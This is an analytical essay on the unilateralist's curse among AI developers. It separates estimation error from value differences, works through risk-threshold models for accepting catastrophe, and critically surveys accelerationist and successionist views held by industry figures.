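# Value disagreement and estimation error among AI developers who judge risk differently

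## The unilateralist's curse and its assumption of shared goals

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one well-meaning member can take it alone, based on its own estimate of whether it would do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the idea its standard form. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries, none of them selfish, can each cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen study the option and decide against it. The twentieth, the most optimistic, estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which decides the matter for everyone and lowers the planet's temperature by almost a degree.

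AI development has a similar structure. Several companies can train and release powerful models without each other's permission, and a bad enough failure at one could harm everybody. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) pointed out that much of ordinary life has safeguards against this kind of problem. For example, a researcher can send a doubtful anti-malaria molecule on for further testing because the later stages exist to catch its side effects. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most where society lacks such protection, which means small chances of enormous harm, thinly regulated fields, and new technologies, and considered future AI an example of all three.

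The standard account assumes, however, that everyone who could take the step wants the same thing, and AI developers may not. Some would run more risk than others to get the benefits sooner, and some would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors. Whether the curse and its remedies apply to developers with different goals depends on the role of the assumption in the model.

### How the model works

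In the model of the unilateralist's curse, N actors can each take some step alone. The step has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would make the world better and negative if it would make the world worse. Each actor sees only V* plus a random error, independent of the other actors' errors, and acts if this estimate is above zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so that nobody should act. An actor holds back as long as its error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, that is, smaller than −V*. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, which gives the probability that an error falls below any chosen number. One actor then holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

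1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If V* = −1, the step is bad by about the size of a typical error. F(1) is roughly 0.841, so a lone actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of several equally careful actors goes ahead is 29% for two actors, almost exactly 50% for four, 58% for five (1 − 0.841^5), and 97% for twenty.

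The group rarely misses a good step. If V* is +1, five actors fail to take the step only when every one of them underestimates its value enough to reject it, which happens about once in ten thousand tries. The group is therefore strongly biased toward action, even though each member is as likely to underestimate as to overestimate, because the highest estimate decides. If any one member can block a step, the lowest estimate decides and good steps are blocked too often.

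The result also requires actors to take their own estimates at face value, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses. Real people seem to come fairly close to doing so. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. Participants usually acted alone too often, because they acted even when their own information only slightly favored it and others might know more. Reluctance to carry sole responsibility for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

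That exception could well apply to the leading AI developers, who are few and know what is at stake. If it does, honest misjudgment may be a smaller part of the problem in AI than the 58% suggests. But Lewis and colleagues studied people who shared a goal, so their results don't measure how people behave when their goals differ.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to offset the group's bias toward unilateral action. They describe three ways to comply.

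If the actors deliberate and honestly share all their evidence, so that everyone reaches the same estimate, their errors largely cancel. With V* = −1, five actors who averaged their estimates would take the bad step about 1% of the time instead of 58%.

When actors can't talk or can't agree, each can move its own belief toward what the others probably think, because they may know better. This is called epistemic deference, and in practice it means requiring a higher estimate of a step's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the values of such steps are centred on zero and spread as widely as the errors, each of four actors should wait for an estimate above 1 instead of above 0. For the step with V* = −1, that cuts the chance that at least one of them acts from 50% to about 9%.

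The actors can also keep their opinions and defer only in what they do, for example by obeying a law or the result of a vote. Bostrom and colleagues offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". If five actors decided by majority vote, they would approve the step with V* = −1 only about 3% of the time.

The arithmetic works because the errors scatter around a single number, so an average or a majority judgment is usually close to it.

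### Where shared goals enter

That single number is V*, and it is the same for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues measure the value of a step by what it contributes to the common good, and they assume that this does not depend on who takes the step. They define the common good broadly. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working-paper version of the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain that wellbeing is part of it, that the distribution of wellbeing may matter too, and that some things may have value of their own. But in another note, which states the problem in terms of game theory, they assume that "all agents share a single utility function", meaning one numerical ranking of outcomes from worse to better.

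A companion paper, Armstrong's (2012) *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, explicitly relies on shared goals. It assumes that all the agents value each outcome equally, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Armstrong then proves that the best strategy they can all follow is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can improve matters by switching strategies. Because the agents are interchangeable, a change of strategy by one of them shifts expected utility in the same direction as a small change by all of them. One agent therefore can't improve on a strategy that is already the best for all of them to follow.

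The argument fails if the agents have different utility functions. A change of strategy by all of them may then raise one agent's expected utility and lower another's, so there is no longer a single best strategy, and an agent who values the step more than the others do may gain by acting differently from the group. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of possibly conscious AI systems, accordingly lists shared goals first among the conditions of the curse. Economists call harmful side effects on other people negative externalities, whether or not the people involved share goals. The essay treats the curse as a special case of these and adds that remedies for the curse do not reliably work for other externalities.

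Some of the original examples do not clearly fit the model's assumption of shared goals. Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm" and would offer some hunting. He misjudged the harm, but his interest in hunting was a matter of taste, and a neighbour who did not hunt could have agreed with all of his forecasts and still decided against releasing the rabbits. The magazine *The Progressive* may be a similar case. Its staff worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 because they thought that secrecy kept nuclear policy away from public scrutiny. The governments that had guarded the secret may have expected different consequences, or they may have cared less about scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge both sources of disagreement once, when they write in the 2016 article that some vetoes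 in the United Nations Security Council presumably reflect differing national interests and others differing estimates of the common good.

A note in the working paper discusses self-interested actors, who can make the wrong decision for the common good for two reasons. An actor's interests may conflict with the common good, or the actor may overestimate how much it would gain from the step. Better information would correct the overestimate but would not resolve the conflict of interest, because an actor in that position already understands its situation.

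The working paper also discusses a cartel of mafia bosses, an example absent from the 2016 article. Any boss can wreck the cartel by pulling out, and society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. In that case, a principle that teaches them to defer to one another would do harm. The principle addresses only people who act for the common good, which would seem to exclude the bosses, but Bostrom and colleagues observe in a note that the bosses might believe they do act for it. They would then follow the principle in good faith and help keep the cartel going.

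This concession matters more than its place in a note suggests. Members of a group can be sincere and still have different goals from the people their actions affect, and deferring to one another serves whatever goals the members share. A group of AI developers who were all comfortable with a large gamble could share their data, average their estimates and hold a vote, and still impose the gamble on everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues recognise part of this problem in the 2016 article, where they imagine that two of the three actors able to take a step favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that a wider vote might be morally preferable in that case, but leave the question open.

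### Estimation error and value difference

Estimation error is the difference between what an actor estimates an action will bring about and what it would actually bring about. Suppose two AI labs are each deciding whether to let a new model run experiments with little supervision. One lab puts the chance of losing control of the model at 1%, and the other puts it at 10%. Both labs would go ahead at 1% and stop at 10%, so they disagree about how dangerous the model is, not about how much risk to accept. A good test or a near miss could bring their estimates together, and they would then make the same choice.

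A value difference is a difference in what actors want or count as good, and it remains even when they agree on every fact and probability. Suppose now that both labs put the chance of losing control at 5% and agree on which diseases the model would help cure and how soon. One lab thinks the risk is worth taking and the other does not. They have different risk thresholds, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which each would still go ahead. Further tests of the model might change the 5% estimate, but they would not show either lab that it had weighed the cures against the catastrophe wrongly.

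Competitive pressure is separate from value difference, since it can push two labs with the same values and estimates into a step that both would prefer nobody to take. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, mixes the terms by applying the name "unilateralist's curse" to a race in which each developer hurries to be first because it trusts its own safety work more than its rivals'. In that race the value of the step depends on who takes it, which the 2016 model rules out.

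From outside, a lab that goes ahead because it underestimates the danger looks much like one that sees the danger and accepts it. Armstrong notes that assessments of rare disasters rely on theoretical models because data are scarce, so different actors reach very different views. This leaves plenty of room for honest error and makes it hard to tell how much of a given disagreement is due to error.

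In the model, removing estimation error shows how it differs from value disagreement. If all actors share a single V* of −1 and make no errors, nobody acts, however many actors there are. Now suppose the value of the step varies from lab to lab, still without errors. Four labs put it at −1, while a fifth cares more about early benefits and puts it at +0.5, which is correct by its own standards. The fifth lab is certain to go ahead, and would do so even if it knew everything the other four know. Whether the group has then acted "too often" depends on whose values are used to judge the step.

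## How values set the level of risk a developer will accept

A developer's risk threshold depends on what it hopes to gain from a step and what it fears to lose. Let B be the benefit if the step succeeds and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both relative to not taking the step at all, and let p be the probability of catastrophe. The developer gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead if

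(1 − p)B > pL

Solving for p gives p < B/(B + L). The risk threshold, written p*, is therefore

p* = B/(B + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two stakes. If a developer thinks the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose three developers are considering the same powerful system and agree that it has a 10% chance of taking control away from humans. The first is cautious and thinks a takeover would be 99 times as bad as success would be good (L = 99B), which gives a threshold of 1%. At a 10% risk it expects to lose 9B (0.9B − 9.9B), so it refuses. The second is more tolerant of risk and thinks a takeover would be four times as bad as success would be good (L = 4B), which gives a threshold of 20%. It expects to gain 0.5B (0.9B − 0.4B), so it goes ahead.

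The third developer also has stakes of four to one, but it is a successionist, meaning it would accept or welcome AI systems replacing humans as the dominant form of intelligence. It counts 60% of AI takeovers as good outcomes, worth as much as success under human control, and the other 40% as catastrophes. If the probability of a takeover is p, the probability of a catastrophe by this developer's standards is 0.4p. It goes ahead as long as 0.4p is below 20%, so its threshold for a takeover is 20%/0.4, or 50%. If it counted 80% of takeovers as good, no probability of takeover would stop it.

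Evidence about the risk still matters to these developers. If tests showed that the risk was 0.5%, all three would go ahead, and if it was 60%, all three would stop. If they agree that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 50%, they may still choose differently.

Two developers with the same values can still differ in p*, because B and L also depend on facts. If one expects AI to cure aging and the other expects slightly better drugs, the first will have a larger B even if both care equally about health. Similarly, a developer with no wish for AI successors might believe that 60% of takeovers would leave humans living well, and it would then have the same 50% threshold as the successionist. Evidence could overturn that belief, but it could not overturn the preference behind the successionist's 60%.

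### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

An extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person's consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3. There is a limit to how good wealth can make a life if γ is above 1, but no limit if γ is 1 or less.

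*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) shows how strongly values affect the extinction risk a society should accept. In its first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because a longer life becomes more valuable to them relative to further consumption. Society should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk.

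If γ is 1, the multiple takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, and society has run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. Jones says he made up the yearly risk of 1%. At 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is already below 6, so it would be best not to start even if γ is 1.

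His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble, so its cutoff is a p* in the sense used here. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking for three possible rewards.

| Value of γ | 10% growth a year | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
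| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk because it would add little wellbeing. With Jones's figure for the value of life, the average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could provide. Unlimited wealth would add the last seventh, but ordinary growth would have provided half of that over time anyway. The remaining gain is one-fourteenth of the total, or 7.1%.

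Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found an even steeper drop in acceptable risk. They imagine a benevolent planner who can build an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may cause immediate extinction. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With γ (which they call θ) at 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%.

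The second figure deserves some caution. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results fit together only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That number looks more like a yearly income in dollars, and it puts people so close to the ceiling that more growth would barely benefit them. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, the same equations would give a limit of about 6%. That is still far below 45%, so γ matters under either assumption, but the claim that only a tiny risk is acceptable depends on the 47,000 figure.

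### Longer lives for people alive today

In the last column of Jones's table, a longer life makes large risks acceptable even when γ is 2 or 3. The limit on the value of wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life, which are also the units used to measure the loss from extinction.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He analyses the choice from a person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how people who exist or will exist anyway fare, and not the creation of further people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die and about 170,000 people die every day.

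His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The possible gain is 1,360 years and the possible loss is 40, so launching raises the life expectancy of people alive today if the risk is below p* = 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

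The 97% cutoff depends largely on a forecast about medicine. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives a cutoff of 33% if a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives.

The simple model also leaves out the option to wait. Bostrom's next model allows the risk to fall as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. His equations imply that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

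(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the threshold is again 97%. If it cuts the risk by 1% a year, the threshold falls to 69%. At 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105) the threshold is 19%, and at 50% a year it is about 3%. A risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year reaches the 19% threshold after 9.4 years, which is the best time to launch. The people in these cases have the same values and differ only in how much they can gain by waiting.

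Bostrom then adds further complications:

- **Discounting:** If people care 3% less about each further year, the cutoff for launching now or never falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the extra life lies far in the future.
- **Quality of life:** If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises again, to about 72%.
- **Diminishing value of extra years:** Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so Bostrom lets each extra year count for somewhat less. This lengthens the best delay, in many cases by less than two years.
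- **Uneven safety progress:** Researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the finished system to study. It is then often best to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's adjustment for the diminishing value of extra years may be too weak. He bases its strength on health economics research, but under the standard formula, someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. That seems hard to reconcile with his own observation about the coin flip.

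Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work and warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. In the forum version, he also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Even people who share the person-affecting view can accept different levels of risk. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. Under his equations, for example, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone who expects to live another sixty should wait until it falls to 13%.

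### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, ignores what living people want, and does not mention consent. He suspects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but his objection does not depend on the exact number. People want many things besides a long and pleasant life, such as the survival of their culture or a world for their grandchildren to grow up in, and extinction would destroy these too.

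Bostrom argues that concern for other people roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Haggstrom points out that this argument covers only people who are already alive. It also leaves out the wish that humanity should continue.

Haggstrom writes that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in Bostrom's models, even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. This is true, but in the basic timing model it happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk starts at 95% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay is 15.5 years.

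Another problem is that these models treat extinction as only a large number of individual deaths. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would probably find the second option monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Jones makes the same assumption and acknowledges that many people would reject it, which could lead to lower thresholds.

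*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to treat the risk of one's own death differently from the risk of human extinction. People who are not purely selfish can partly make up for the first risk by having children, who may outlive them, but having children offers no protection against extinction. Someone could therefore accept a dangerous operation for themselves and reject the same odds for humanity without being inconsistent, which limits the comparison with surgery.

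The objection about consent is different because it concerns who may set the threshold. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A developer could have a reasonable p* and still lack the right to apply it to everybody else.

### Future generations and discounting

Extinction is a much greater loss on a view that also counts people who will be born only if humanity survives. Suppose the tolerant developer, with L = 4B, begins to count these people. If this makes the loss 25 times as large and leaves the benefit unchanged, the developer's threshold falls from 20% to about 1%. But if AI would also improve those future lives, the benefit grows as well. If the benefit also becomes 25 times as large, the threshold stays at 20%.

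When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk fell in one case and rose in another. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth as the reward, it fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because later generations would have become rich without AI and so had little to gain from taking the risk. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. This increase partly reflects his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, someone who counts all of them equally would accept a risk of up to 50%.

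These figures still compare using AI now with never using it. If waiting makes AI safer, counting future people gives a strong reason to wait, because they can still benefit after a delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from an impersonal view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction.

Two developers who agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer may still want to launch decades apart because their values differ. For a person-affecting developer, the harm in waiting is that 1 in 40 people alive today die each year. For a developer who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, it is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose this chance is 0.1% and safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1% for the developer focused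 on long-run survival, and 19% for the person-affecting developer.

Discounting, or caring less about the future because it is further away, can lower or raise the threshold p*. It lowers p* when the benefits arrive late. This is why it reduces Bostrom's cutoff from 97% to 44%, and why the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model falls from 69% to 34% when the discount rate rises from 1% to 5% and γ is 1. When AI brings unlimited wealth at once, discounting can raise p*, because an impatient person gets the full benefit now and cares less about the generations that extinction would prevent. An impatient developer will therefore not necessarily accept more risk.

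### When others bear the loss

A developer may also have a high threshold because most of the possible loss would fall on other people. Suppose the world would gain B from success and lose 99B in a catastrophe, so that the threshold for the world as a whole is 1%. A company's founder expects a tenth of the gain and a thousandth of the loss. If the founder counts only this personal gain of 0.1B and loss of 0.099B, the founder's threshold p* is about 50%.

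The founder, who is thinking only about personal gain, has the same threshold as the successionist, who was thinking about what would be good for the universe. Real developers are unlikely to be as selfish as the founder, but even a partly selfish one will have a threshold above 1% if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the loss. Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence as reasons some people might want AI sooner than their interest in a long life would justify. Glory may be the hardest of these to share, since people are likely to remember whoever builds it first.

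### Unusual stakes and an unusual attitude to gambling

The rule for p* assumes that developers care only about the average result, but some people also dislike gambling itself. Suppose a developer with stakes of four to one knows the probability of catastrophe, p, but gives it twice its normal weight. It goes ahead only if 2p is below 20%, so its threshold is 10%. A developer with stakes of nine to one and no dislike of gambling has the same threshold.

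Nobody could tell from a single decision whether a developer enjoys gambling or has unusual stakes, but the developer's other choices might help. Someone who enjoys gambling is likely to take unusual risks with money or a career too, whereas someone with unusual stakes may be bold only about AI. For example, a successionist could insure the house, avoid motorcycles and still accept a 50% chance of an AI takeover.

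The economic models do not separate value disagreement from estimation error well. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a single number describes how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people, how willing they are to shift consumption between years, and how much extinction risk they will accept. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that these three things may have little to do with one another, and that nobody knows how such preferences should be combined across a whole population.

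They warn that a few people, such as political leaders or the heads of leading AI companies, will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI. They think these people's public appearances and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. The preferences of a few would then override those of society. In their model, a planner with γ at 1 represents this situation, and the acceptable risk could rise from 0.28% to 45% as a result.

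The concern is reasonable, but Growiec and Prettner did not measure any leader's attitude to risk. They note that competitors or other countries may make leaders feel they have to gamble. A leader may also believe that the risk is low. Jones's model implies the opposite about wealth, because rich people in it have less to gain from further growth and so should be more cautious than poor people. If wealthy founders do accept unusually high risks, a desire for more consumption is probably not the main reason. The hope of a much longer life, the hope of a place in history, or a high value placed on AI successors would explain it better.

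A high risk threshold does not have to mean indifference to safety. With γ at 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction if the only alternative were to give up the technology. The same planner would also sacrifice 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk.

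## Accelerationist, successionist and precautionary values among AI developers

People in and around the AI industry have published views that resemble those of the three imaginary developers in the previous section. Accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible. Successionists would accept or welcome AI systems as humanity's successors. People with precautionary values care most about keeping humanity alive and in control, and would accept slower progress to do so.

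People rarely publish their values separately from their forecasts. The argument that AI should not be delayed because people would die in the meantime, for example, combines a forecast (faster AI would prevent many deaths) with a value (preventing those deaths matters more than whatever the delay would protect). One way to separate the two is to ask whether someone would still favour faster development if the forecast turned out to be false.

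### Accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in May 2022 with posts by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), an early statement of the movement's ideas, Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from thermodynamics, writing that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings, and that arrangements which do this well are more likely to survive and multiply. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency, and expect it to favour ever larger and smarter civilizations. They think central planners understand too little about complex systems to guide the process well, and conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process.

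The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his creed, but his values are more conventional than theirs. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) calls growth progress because it leads to more knowledge, wellbeing and life. Andreessen would like the world to have 50 billion people or more, and he insists that the machines "work for us". Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. All three want rapid progress today, but if machines stopped serving people, Andreessen would lose his main reason for wanting it, while the other two might keep theirs.

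The main accelerationist claims divide roughly like this:

| Claim | Forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is inevitable | If one developer holds back, others will build the same thing | None |
| AI is only a machine | It will not develop goals that conflict with people's goals | None |
| Delay costs lives | Faster AI would prevent many deaths | Preventing those deaths justifies the risks of haste |
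| Growth is good | Growth makes lives longer and better | Technical progress and adventure are worth having for their own sake |
| People should follow the "will of the universe" | Larger and smarter civilizations will win out | Their success is good, whether or not they are human |

Even if the thermodynamics is correct, it gives nobody a reason to want what it predicts. In a comment under the *Notes*, a reader imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could nourish younger living things. The woman would still want the treatment even if the doctor were right about the nutrients.

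The claim of inevitability has more practical effect. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". This belief can raise a developer's risk threshold without changing their values, because the benefit B and the loss L of going ahead are measured relative to holding back. Suppose a developer is sure that a rival will build the same dangerous system a year later, with the same result. If the developer goes ahead and the system kills everyone, humanity loses one year rather than its whole future. Even a developer who dreads extinction could then accept a high risk to get the benefits a year sooner. But the forecast would be wrong if the few companies able to build such systems all agreed to wait.

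Andreessen's most important forecast is that the risk is close to zero. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive" and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument is weak because a system can defeat people without being alive, as chess programs do. But anyone who puts the risk near zero will favour going ahead at almost any threshold for acceptable risk, so his enthusiasm is poor evidence of how much risk he would accept if he thought the danger was real.

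Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that the greatest risk of AI is that China, rather than the West, will achieve global dominance in it. This view combines a forecast about who might win with a preference about who should hold power.

Andreessen also calls it "a form of murder" when people die because others held back AI that would have saved them. Most people distinguish between killing and failing to save. They would not call a company a murderer for never starting research on a drug, though they might well blame a government that banned a drug it knew to work. Even someone who sees no difference between the two has to weigh the deaths from holding AI back against the deaths from a catastrophic launch, which requires estimating how likely each outcome is.

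People who favour speed for the sake of those now alive can make a more careful case, as Bostrom did with his calculations of life expectancy. Their case rests on the common value that the lives of real people should not count for almost nothing beside those of a vast hypothetical population. To justify haste, they must also predict that the risk is low or that safety research will be slow to reduce it, and that advanced AI is the only quick route to much longer lives. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI systems could slow aging within a few decades, far fewer people would die because of the delay.

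Some accelerationists may also value progress for its own sake. Andreessen mostly treats growth as a means to better lives, but he calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do, and he praises adventure and "leaps into the unknown". Evidence about safety would not change a love of adventure, though people could presumably seek adventure in ways that endanger fewer others.

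### Successionism

Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, and Elon Musk quarrelled about succession at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and that Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. The disagreement reportedly ended their friendship. The physicist Max Tegmark remembered Page arguing that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Page also wanted to let the best minds win, according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

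These are other people's recollections, not a statement by Page. If they are accurate, he made a forecast when he called digital life natural and a value judgment when he called it desirable. The phrase about the best minds combines the two, because the minds that win a struggle for power may not be the best in any other way.

Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta professor and Turing Award winner, has defended succession at greater length. In *The future of AI*, he describes AI as an "inevitable next big step" for the universe and says people should embrace it with courage and pride. He has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He believes that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, and he told NUS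 News that such control would stifle cooperation.

Several of these claims are forecasts. Sutton expects that AI will surpass humans, that central authorities will abuse their power, and that humans and AI systems will be capable of living together peacefully. If he is right about the last of these, succession might do people little harm. His values become clearer when he considers whether AI systems would decide to wipe out humanity. In the extracts on Slashdot, he says that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK for humans to go if they were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. An AI that destroyed humanity and then produced nothing of value would not meet that condition.

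Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison gives some reason to oppose permanent control, because keeping a conscious and trustworthy being under threat of shutdown forever would need a justification. It is a weaker argument for accepting human extinction. Parents expect their children to make their own choices, but few would agree to be killed by them, and societies restrain adults who kill. Parents also know roughly what kind of mind a child will have, whereas a developer training a new kind of mind does not.

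Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets out more explicit conditions for succession. He thinks advanced AI should aim at a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. This definition comes from a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part. Faggella has described consciousness as a flame that humanity carries, perhaps only for now. A worthy successor would therefore have to be conscious, and would also have to spread consciousness or create kinds of value beyond human reach. Some AI takeovers would not meet these conditions, and he discussed succession scenarios to avoid in an interview for the NonZero Newsletter (2026).

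Conditions like these make a successionist's risk threshold depend partly on facts. The successionist developer in the previous section counted 60% of AI takeovers as good and would accept up to a 50% probability of takeover. Suppose the 60% is its estimate of the chance that a victorious AI would be conscious. If research lowered that estimate to 10%, the developer would count 90% of takeovers as catastrophes, and its threshold would fall from 50% to about 22% (20%/0.9), even though it would prefer conscious successors to humans as much as before.

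### The New York symposium and control of frontier models

In September 2025, Faggella brought together supporters of the idea, and some opponents, at the New York Academy of Sciences. A reporter who attended the invitation-only symposium described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Former congressman Brad Carson, one of the speakers, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

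Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said they wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the change. Some guests were transhumanists, who want to improve humans with technology and keep some version of humanity going. A researcher at a major AI company was more radical. He said it would be okay if humans did not survive at all, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

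The researcher's remark is direct evidence that at least one employee of a major AI company would accept human extinction. Attendance is much weaker evidence, because Carson and the reporter attended without sharing Faggella's view, and some lab staff may have come out of curiosity or to argue. Faggella chose the guests, so the mood in the room can't show how common successionism is inside the labs. The reporter could name only the keynote speakers, and does not say how many people each lab sent or what their jobs are. Their jobs matter because an executive who approves releases would have much more influence than a junior researcher.

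The Vox reporter nevertheless writes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. But Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says in the extracts on Slashdot that he thinks few people actually believe in replacing humanity, though those who do hold very influential positions. He also says he often hears AI researchers complain that people are too attached to their own species. Lanier knows the industry well, but he names nobody and is reporting conversations at dinners and parties.

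Most of the successionists and accelerationists who have spoken publicly do not control a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Landymore notes that Sutton does not make the decisions at big technology companies. Page no longer runs Google. Faggella has a research business, Verdon a computer hardware company and Andreessen an investment firm. Musk does run a frontier developer, xAI, but in 2015 he was the one defending humanity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but that boast is about speed and doesn't make clear what he thinks of succession. None of these accounts identifies a successionist who currently decides whether to release a frontier model.

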